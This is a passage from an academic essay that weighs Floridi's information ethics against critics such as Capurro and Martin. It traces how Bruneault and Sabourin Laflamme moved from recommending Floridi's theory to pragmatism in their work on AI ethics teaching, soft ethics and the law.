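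Suppose the engineers find that late-night recommendations keep teenagers from getting enough sleep. They could switch the algorithm off after ten o'clock, but several small channels in a minority language get most of their viewers at night and would have to close. Either choice damages something, and the engineers can't avoid this by doing nothing, because Floridi treats the absence of a process as a process too. His ranking of entities places the people above the software, but it doesn't determine which choice is better, because both would harm people.

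Choosing a different level of abstraction doesn't settle it either. The lost sleep may look more serious if the engineers think about individuals, and the lost channels if they think about communities. Floridi says the right level depends on the purpose of the description, but here people disagree about the purpose. A utilitarian might also fail to decide, for lack of data, but would know what data to look for.

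### Capurro's objections and Floridi's replies

The information ethicist Rafael Capurro (2008) criticized the foundation of the theory in *On Floridi's Metaphysical Foundation of Information Ecology*, arguing that things have no value in themselves and acquire it only when people use and exchange them. A diamond, for example, is worth something because people want it. People are different because they do the valuing, so Capurro calls them "invaluable" and compares this with Kant's distinction between things that have a price and persons who have dignity.

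Floridi replied that valuing something may mean recognising a value it already has. He asked whether Capurro would have no value if nobody valued him. Capurro answered that persons are not things, and that there would be no need for a stock market if people merely recognised value that things already had. Neither argument settles much. Capurro already agrees that persons matter whatever others think of them, so Floridi's question doesn't show that a stone has value of its own. And the stock market sets prices, which can differ from other kinds of worth.

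In the book, Floridi tries to shift the burden of proof by arguing that people should treat everything as valuable until someone gives a reason not to. He points out that people once denied the worth of slaves, women and foreigners. But those people could suffer and had plans that others thwarted, which are reasons to include them that don't apply to a stone. Floridi concedes that people may need a "spiritualistic" kind of naturalism to find his view attractive, and it is hard to expect that of a software company.

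Other critics misread Floridi and complained that he makes a vat of toxic waste as valuable as a human being. He replies that everything can have some worth without having equal worth, just as all physical objects have a size but aren't all the same size. The problem with this analogy is that people can measure size but have no similar way to measure worth.

Capurro also called the four principles impracticable. He wrote that nobody can prevent all entropy, including their own death, and that anyone who deletes a computer virus or an unwanted email destroys information. In 2007 people sent nearly 97 billion emails a day, more than 40 billion of them spam. Floridi can answer most of these objections. By entropy he doesn't mean physical decay, and stronger claims can override an entity's claim to exist, so people may destroy a disease-causing virus or delete spam for the sake of everything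 else.

This is harder to reconcile with the rest of what Floridi says. In one chapter, he writes that an increase in entropy is sometimes inevitable but "never morally justified". In another, he writes that destroying an entity may be mandatory. He could mean that some duties are tragic, and a person does wrong even by choosing the best option available. That is a respectable position in moral philosophy, but it provides no way to determine which option is best.

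Floridi answers the complaint that his theory gives no practical guidance by comparing it to a physics textbook, which won't repair a car, and to the declaration of human rights, which won't settle a case of stalking at work. He relies on practical wisdom for the details. The comparison with human rights is fair, but courts have spent decades working out how to apply those rights, and a physics textbook at least explains how to compare two forces. Mökander (2021) met the same difficulty when he applied information ethics to the design of AI in *On the Limits of Design*. He wrote that assuming some states of the infosphere are better than others leaves open the hard question of which ones people should prefer.

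### Does the theory meet the three conditions?

Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme say that information ethics meets all three of their conditions. It clearly avoids instrumentalism, since Floridi thinks technology changes the people who use it. On balance it also avoids determinism, though less clearly. Floridi calls the information revolution irreversible and says that "resistance is futile" when officials try to slow the flow of information, but he also holds people responsible for shaping the infosphere and says that its future isn't settled. But his four principles include no forecast about AI, so someone who expected superintelligence next year could adopt them. The "reasonably deflationary" part of the condition comes from Floridi's separate opinion about the technology.

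The condition about social and political setting has the weakest support. Floridi's theory is compatible with it but doesn't yet meet it. The French article mentions levels of abstraction and then lists four of Floridi's political ideas, including a new definition of power and a continual questioning of consent, but says it has no room to develop them. It describes the theory as complementary to political criticism of AI. That may be true, but none of the theory's four principles mentions power or the distribution of benefits. The owner of a data centre and a person who labels images for low pay are both informational entities, and a critic would need another theory to explain what is wrong with the relationship between them.

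Floridi is strongest in rethinking the classical theories. He changes what counts morally and explains at length why, though the passages on whether entropy is ever justified weaken his claim to coherence. The revision also affects AI less than Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme suggest. Most disputes about AI concern human beings, and where the entities are human beings, Floridi writes, "we refer to the analysis of human rights". In those cases he returns to something close to "ethics as usual", and the French article says that the theory isn't supposed to replace the classical ones.

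### The lists of principles that Floridi co-wrote

Floridi has also written about AI ethics in much more familiar terms. AI4People's 2018 framework and his 2019 article with Josh Cowls set out the same five principles: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence, autonomy, justice and explicability, which means roughly that people can understand how a system works and who is responsible for it. He kept these principles in his 2023 book *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. An introduction to the book on Syndicate, a website that hosts discussions of academic books, describes them as closely aligned with existing bioethics.

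Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme cite neither list in either language. The omission matters because they criticise such lists and then recommend Floridi, who helped write two of them.

The five principles partly match information ethics. Avoiding harm is close to not causing entropy, and doing good is close to removing it and promoting flourishing. This is unsurprising, since Floridi had already compared his four principles with those of medical ethics. Autonomy is harder to match, but he does say that privacy protects people's freedom to change who they are. Justice is harder still, because the impartiality he requires towards everything that exists doesn't settle how to divide money or risk among human beings. An algorithm that nobody understands need not destroy or corrupt anything, so a demand for explicability would need a further argument, perhaps that people can't prevent damage they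 can't foresee.

The lists are compatible with Floridi's theory but don't follow from it without extra premises. A Kantian or a utilitarian could endorse them just as easily, which is probably an advantage for a document that governments and companies are supposed to accept. Floridi works this way because he distinguishes between finding out what is right and persuading people to do it. For example, he welcomes growing opposition to the death penalty in the United States even if people oppose it only because executions cost too much. On this reading, he uses information ethics to justify the lists but offers them to people who don't share that theory.

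That would make Floridi's position consistent, but it doesn't help Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme much. If people can agree on the five principles without information ethics, the theory is useful here only if it settles questions the principles leave open, such as what to do when autonomy and beneficence conflict. Its four principles about entropy don't settle that question.

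## How the authors and other scholars have used the paper

In 2021 Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme recommended information ethics, but they used little of it in the three longer texts they published over the next two years. They kept their criticism of existing AI ethics and looked for an alternative in pragmatism, the American tradition of Charles Sanders Peirce and John Dewey, who judged ideas by the difference they make in practice.

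### A framework for teaching AI ethics

In February 2022, Bruneault and colleagues published a guide to what students should be able to do after a college or university course in AI ethics. They reviewed the literature, surveyed the courses offered in Quebec and interviewed 26 people, including Maclure and Feenberg. The guide's third author was André Mondoux of UQAM's media school.

They define competence in AI ethics as the ability to act autonomously and responsibly in ethical situations that involve AI. A competent student notices that a situation raises an ethical problem, thinks it through and discusses it with others. The student should be able to do this in four fields: the technical workings of a system, the moral dilemmas it raises, its social setting, and the laws and codes that apply to it. Their example for the social setting is predictive policing, where a student should be able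 to spot possible discriminatory effects, analyse the politics and economics behind the practice, and discuss what to do.

The three authors' framework does not use information ethics. They cite Floridi only for the list of principles he wrote with Cowls, and the French article only as a map of approaches. They keep two ideas from 2021, warning students against very hypothetical questions and against treating technology as neutral. They also require students to learn the classical theories and their limits, but they say only that AI may require people to rework some of the principles, which is weaker than the 2021 demand for a general rethinking.

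They give three reasons for choosing pragmatism, which Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme repeat in their other texts of 2022 and 2023:

- Pragmatists are anti-foundationalists. They think people may have to revise any belief, so nobody should derive every duty from a single principle.
- They are anti-dualists, who find it useful to distinguish the individual from society, or technology from society, but deny that these exist independently of each other.
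- They are anti-sceptics. People can doubt any belief but not all of them at once, so an inquiry should start from a specific problem.

The first reason also seems to count against information ethics. The authors use it against the classical theories, each of which starts from one basic principle, but Floridi also derives people's duties from one idea, the worth of informational entities. The authors don't discuss this. A pragmatist could still use Floridi's principles as one set of considerations among several, though they would have a much smaller role than they had in 2021.

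### Soft ethics and the law

Floridi is more prominent in *Droit et soft ethics dans l'encadrement normatif de l'IA*, a long article in which Sabourin Laflamme and Bruneault (2022) ask what ethics can add to the law. They admit that companies have used codes of ethics as public relations, a practice known as "ethics washing". Some critics have concluded that AI ethics is useless or even harmful, because it distracts legislators from passing binding laws. The two authors regret this reaction and argue that ethics was never supposed to replace the law.

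They borrow a distinction between "hard" and "soft" ethics from a 2018 article by Floridi. Hard ethics concerns what the law ought to be, and soft ethics concerns what people should do beyond what the law already requires. For example, whether the law should allow hospitals to use programs that rank patients is a question of hard ethics. If the law does allow them, whether a particular hospital should use a particular program is a question of soft ethics.

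The authors had a practical reason to care about soft ethics. Under the European and Canadian bills of the time, probably only high-risk systems would have faced strict assessment, so most AI would have escaped it. They also draw on the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, who argues that ethics is more than law because people in a democracy disagree about how to live, and a state that turned a complete morality into law would be totalitarian. She adds that ethics is also less than law, since it can't give people the stable and predictable rules they need from a legal system.

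Sabourin Laflamme and Bruneault still praise information ethics here as an original contribution that makes up for some weaknesses of the classical theories. They take only the one distinction from Floridi, for lack of space. That distinction doesn't depend on his views about entropy, and a utilitarian could use it just as well. They also describe Floridi as largely a pragmatist, because he wants ethics to solve particular problems. This description fits his work on governance better than his claim that everything that exists has some moral worth, a kind of metaphysical claim that pragmatists tend to avoid.

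Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme hadn't abandoned information ethics, though. Their bibliography lists another of their 2022 publications, a book chapter. In its title, they call information ethics a "theoretical foundation" for judging AI systems and designing them morally. This seems inconsistent with their anti-foundationalism, unless they meant "foundation" loosely.

To explain how soft ethics should work, they adapt a classification by the philosopher Federica Lucivero. She contrasts technology assessment, in which people study a technology's likely effects, with institutional ethics, in which committees apply moral principles. Sabourin Laflamme and Bruneault add the question of who does the work, which gives four extreme types, each with its own weakness:

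| | Experts do the work | Affected people take part |
|---|---|---|
| **Technology assessment** | Precise reports on risks, with little moral justification and no public voice | Consultations on whether people will accept a technology, whatever their reasons |
| **Institutional ethics** | Charters by specialists, or abstract philosophical debate | Public declarations of principles, with little technical or philosophical expertise |

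They recommend a middle position that combines the strengths of all four. Their example is Z-Inspection, in which specialists from several disciplines examine a system with the people responsible for deploying it. The participants imagine realistic ways people might use the system and look for problems that could follow.

This is more practical than anything in the 2021 argument, but placing an approach in the middle of a map doesn't explain how to carry it out. If the experts think a system is safe and the patients don't want it, someone has to decide whose view counts for more. The authors leave the details of the combination to later research. Z-Inspection also takes its framework from the European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines, so even their preferred process begins with a list of principles.

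### The socio-technical deficit

Sabourin Laflamme and Bruneault (2023) went further towards pragmatism in *Including a Social Perspective In AI Ethics*, a paper for a computer ethics conference in Chicago. They argue that moral philosophy has a "social deficit" because philosophers have mostly asked what an individual should choose, and have neglected the social conditions that allow people to act on their choices or stop them. For example, an engineer may want to make a hiring program fair, but advice about the engineer's duties won't help much if the employer rewards speed and the engineer has no power to delay the release.

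Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme use the term "socio-technical deficit" for the failure to interpret technology in its social context. They find this deficit in instrumentalism and in the lists of principles. They also criticize the classical theories for encouraging people to think of AI as a kind of person, and so to ask whether engineers should build a utilitarian robot or a Kantian one. Most AI systems, they argue, don't resemble people, and they cite facial recognition and recommendation algorithms as examples. This argument has dated now that conversational systems are common, but its main point survives. A company still decides what a chatbot is for and how it makes money, and we learn little about those decisions by asking which moral theory the chatbot follows.

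The charge that the classical theories neglect the social setting of moral questions is too broad. Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme themselves credit John Rawls and Martha Nussbaum with addressing that setting. Rawls set out the political conditions of a just society, and Nussbaum asked which social structures people need to develop their abilities. Both work with ideas from the older traditions, so a philosopher can apparently correct the neglect without giving those traditions up.

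The authors update the 2021 spectrum. They describe a first wave of inflationary AI ethics from the 2000s to the mid-2010s, a more deflationary period after it, and a dramatic return of inflationary ideas in 2023. Their evidence for the return is an open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with extreme risks, asked developers to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter is certainly inflationary, since its signatories feared that humanity would lose control of its civilisation, but it is a poor example of substantialism, because people who call for a pause must think that a pause is possible.

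Pragmatism is supposed to correct the deficit by changing how people do ethics. Peirce held that the meaning of an idea lies in its practical effects, so people who want a "fair" hiring program would have to say what it should do differently. He also preferred testing a belief against experience to clinging to it, accepting it on authority, or deducing it from first principles. Dewey added that inquiry is social and that democracy is both a form of government and a way of living together by experiment. Sabourin Laflamme and Bruneault conclude that AI ethics should be a continuing public deliberation that includes everyone with a stake in a system, especially marginalised groups.

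They connect this with Feenberg's critical theory, which had no place on their 2021 line. Following the philosopher Larry Hickman, they argue that Feenberg has moved close to pragmatism, since he rejects the idea that technology has a fixed essence and sees technical decisions as compromises between competing interests. Pragmatists contribute a method of deliberation, and critical theorists an analysis of who dominates whom. This combination meets the demand for a social and political ethics better than information ethics did, because Floridi doesn't mention power in his four principles.

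The authors cite Floridi only once, for the idea that the many people who design and use AI share responsibility for it. They now say that pragmatism avoids "certain pitfalls in AI ethics", almost exactly what they claimed for information ethics in the title of their 2021 paper. They don't retract the earlier recommendation or explain how the two theories fit together. In *Repenser la question sociale en éthique de l’IA*, a conference abstract she wrote alone, Sabourin Laflamme (2023) presents Dewey's ethics as the remedy for the same two deficits and doesn't mention Floridi.

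### Two other arguments for an informational approach

Other scholars have argued for an informational approach without relying on the 2021 paper. The closest to it is *Digital Technologies, Ethical Questions, and the Need of an Informational Framework* (2018) by Russo, a philosopher then at the University of Amsterdam. Russo observes that people who expect digital technology to bring paradise and people who expect it to bring disaster both assume that it puts society on a path nobody can leave. Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme make the same point about "panic or deliverance", and Russo also turns to Floridi for an alternative.

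Russo's main argument is that people create both technology and the situations in which they later have to choose, so they are responsible for both. Moral philosophers often start with an existing dilemma, but Russo wants them to ask how people got into it. In the case of the Moral Machine, they would ask who designed the car and the road, and why anyone had to choose between victims.

This is a good reason to look beyond individual dilemmas, but it doesn't refute determinism. A determinist can agree that people make every machine and still insist that competition leaves them no real alternative. Russo's more useful evidence, from Feenberg and historians of technology, is that society changes technology as well as the reverse, which is hard to explain if technology develops by its own laws.

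Russo also claims less for Floridi's approach than Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme did, calling it a conceptual framework and denying that it is another ethical theory. Someone using it would first ask whether information is serving as a resource, a product or a target, then which agents are involved, then how they created the situation, and only then what is right or wrong. This version is easier to defend because it doesn't need the principles about entropy. But the last step still requires a moral theory, which could be a classical one. Russo's version therefore supports the 2021 paper's view of technology much more than its call for a new ethics.

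Bester and Fischer instead argue that the ethics of AI can count as a branch of information ethics, because scholars of information ethics already study how people create, store, share and use information, and AI systems now do all of these things. Those scholars were familiar with questions about privacy, unequal access and misleading content well before the recent growth of AI.

This is an argument about how to organise academic subjects. It does not support Floridi's theory, and one of the scholars Bester and Fischer rely on most is Capurro, who rejected that theory's foundations. They also raise a problem for anyone who treats personal data as part of a person. They report that Western cultures connect privacy with the individual self, while Buddhist cultures connect it with the "non-self" and African cultures with a collective self. These generalisations are very broad, but if some people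 think of themselves mainly as members of a family or community, it is less clear whose consent a company needs before using data about them.

### Martin's objection

Martin would probably find all of these proposals too timid. His article is mostly a written version of a talk from November 2019, before Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme published their paper, so it isn't a reply to them. He attacks Maclure, the Montreal Declaration and UNESCO's plans for international standards as examples. He objects that such people discuss how to build AI responsibly without ever asking whether anyone should build it.

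Martin cites the ethicists' closeness to the developers as part of his evidence. Marc-Antoine Dilhac, the philosopher who chaired the Declaration's scientific committee, became an associate member of Mila, the Montreal AI institute where Bengio works, and joined a federal advisory council that Bengio chaired. Martin also contrasts the Declaration's promise of a just society with the oil company Suncor's plan to cut about 500 truck-driving jobs as it introduced autonomous trucks.

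These examples draw on an argument by the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis, who thought that people had turned to ethics because they had given up on politics. If a house is badly built, he wrote, the people inside can only patch it up. For Martin, the house is capitalism, and ethicists who try to make an algorithm less sexist or racist are patching it while reassuring the public that someone is dealing with the problem.

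The links between ethicists and developers are a good reason to doubt the ethicists' independence, but they don't show that the Declaration made the public more willing to accept AI, as Martin's charge of legitimation requires. One of his footnotes also complicates the charge. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Mila developed a contact-tracing app with advice from several ethicists, including Maclure. Martin says the Canadian government rejected the app because Mila wanted to collect too much personal data, and that Maclure became more critical of the institute. The ethicists had made the project more respectable, as Martin would expect, but concern for privacy, which he considers too weak to restrain anyone, seems to have helped stop it.

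Sabourin Laflamme and Bruneault share much of Martin's diagnosis, including his concerns about ethics washing, unequal power and the myth of neutral technology. They disagree with him about the remedy, because they think ethics and political critique complement each other and public deliberation can make technology a political question again. Soft ethics also addresses part of his complaint, since people who assess a system may conclude that nobody should use it. But they would reach that conclusion one system at a time, and Martin wants people to question the economy that keeps producing such systems.

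The disagreement depends largely on what happens after the deliberation. If a company can consult everyone and then do as it likes, Martin is right that consultation mainly helps it to win acceptance. Sabourin Laflamme and Bruneault recognised this danger in their 2022 article, which criticises consultations that aim only to avoid a hostile public reaction. Their best answer is in the same article, where they call the law irreplaceable and expect some assessments to show that legislators need to change it. If legislators acted on those results, deliberation would have consequences that a company couldn't ignore.
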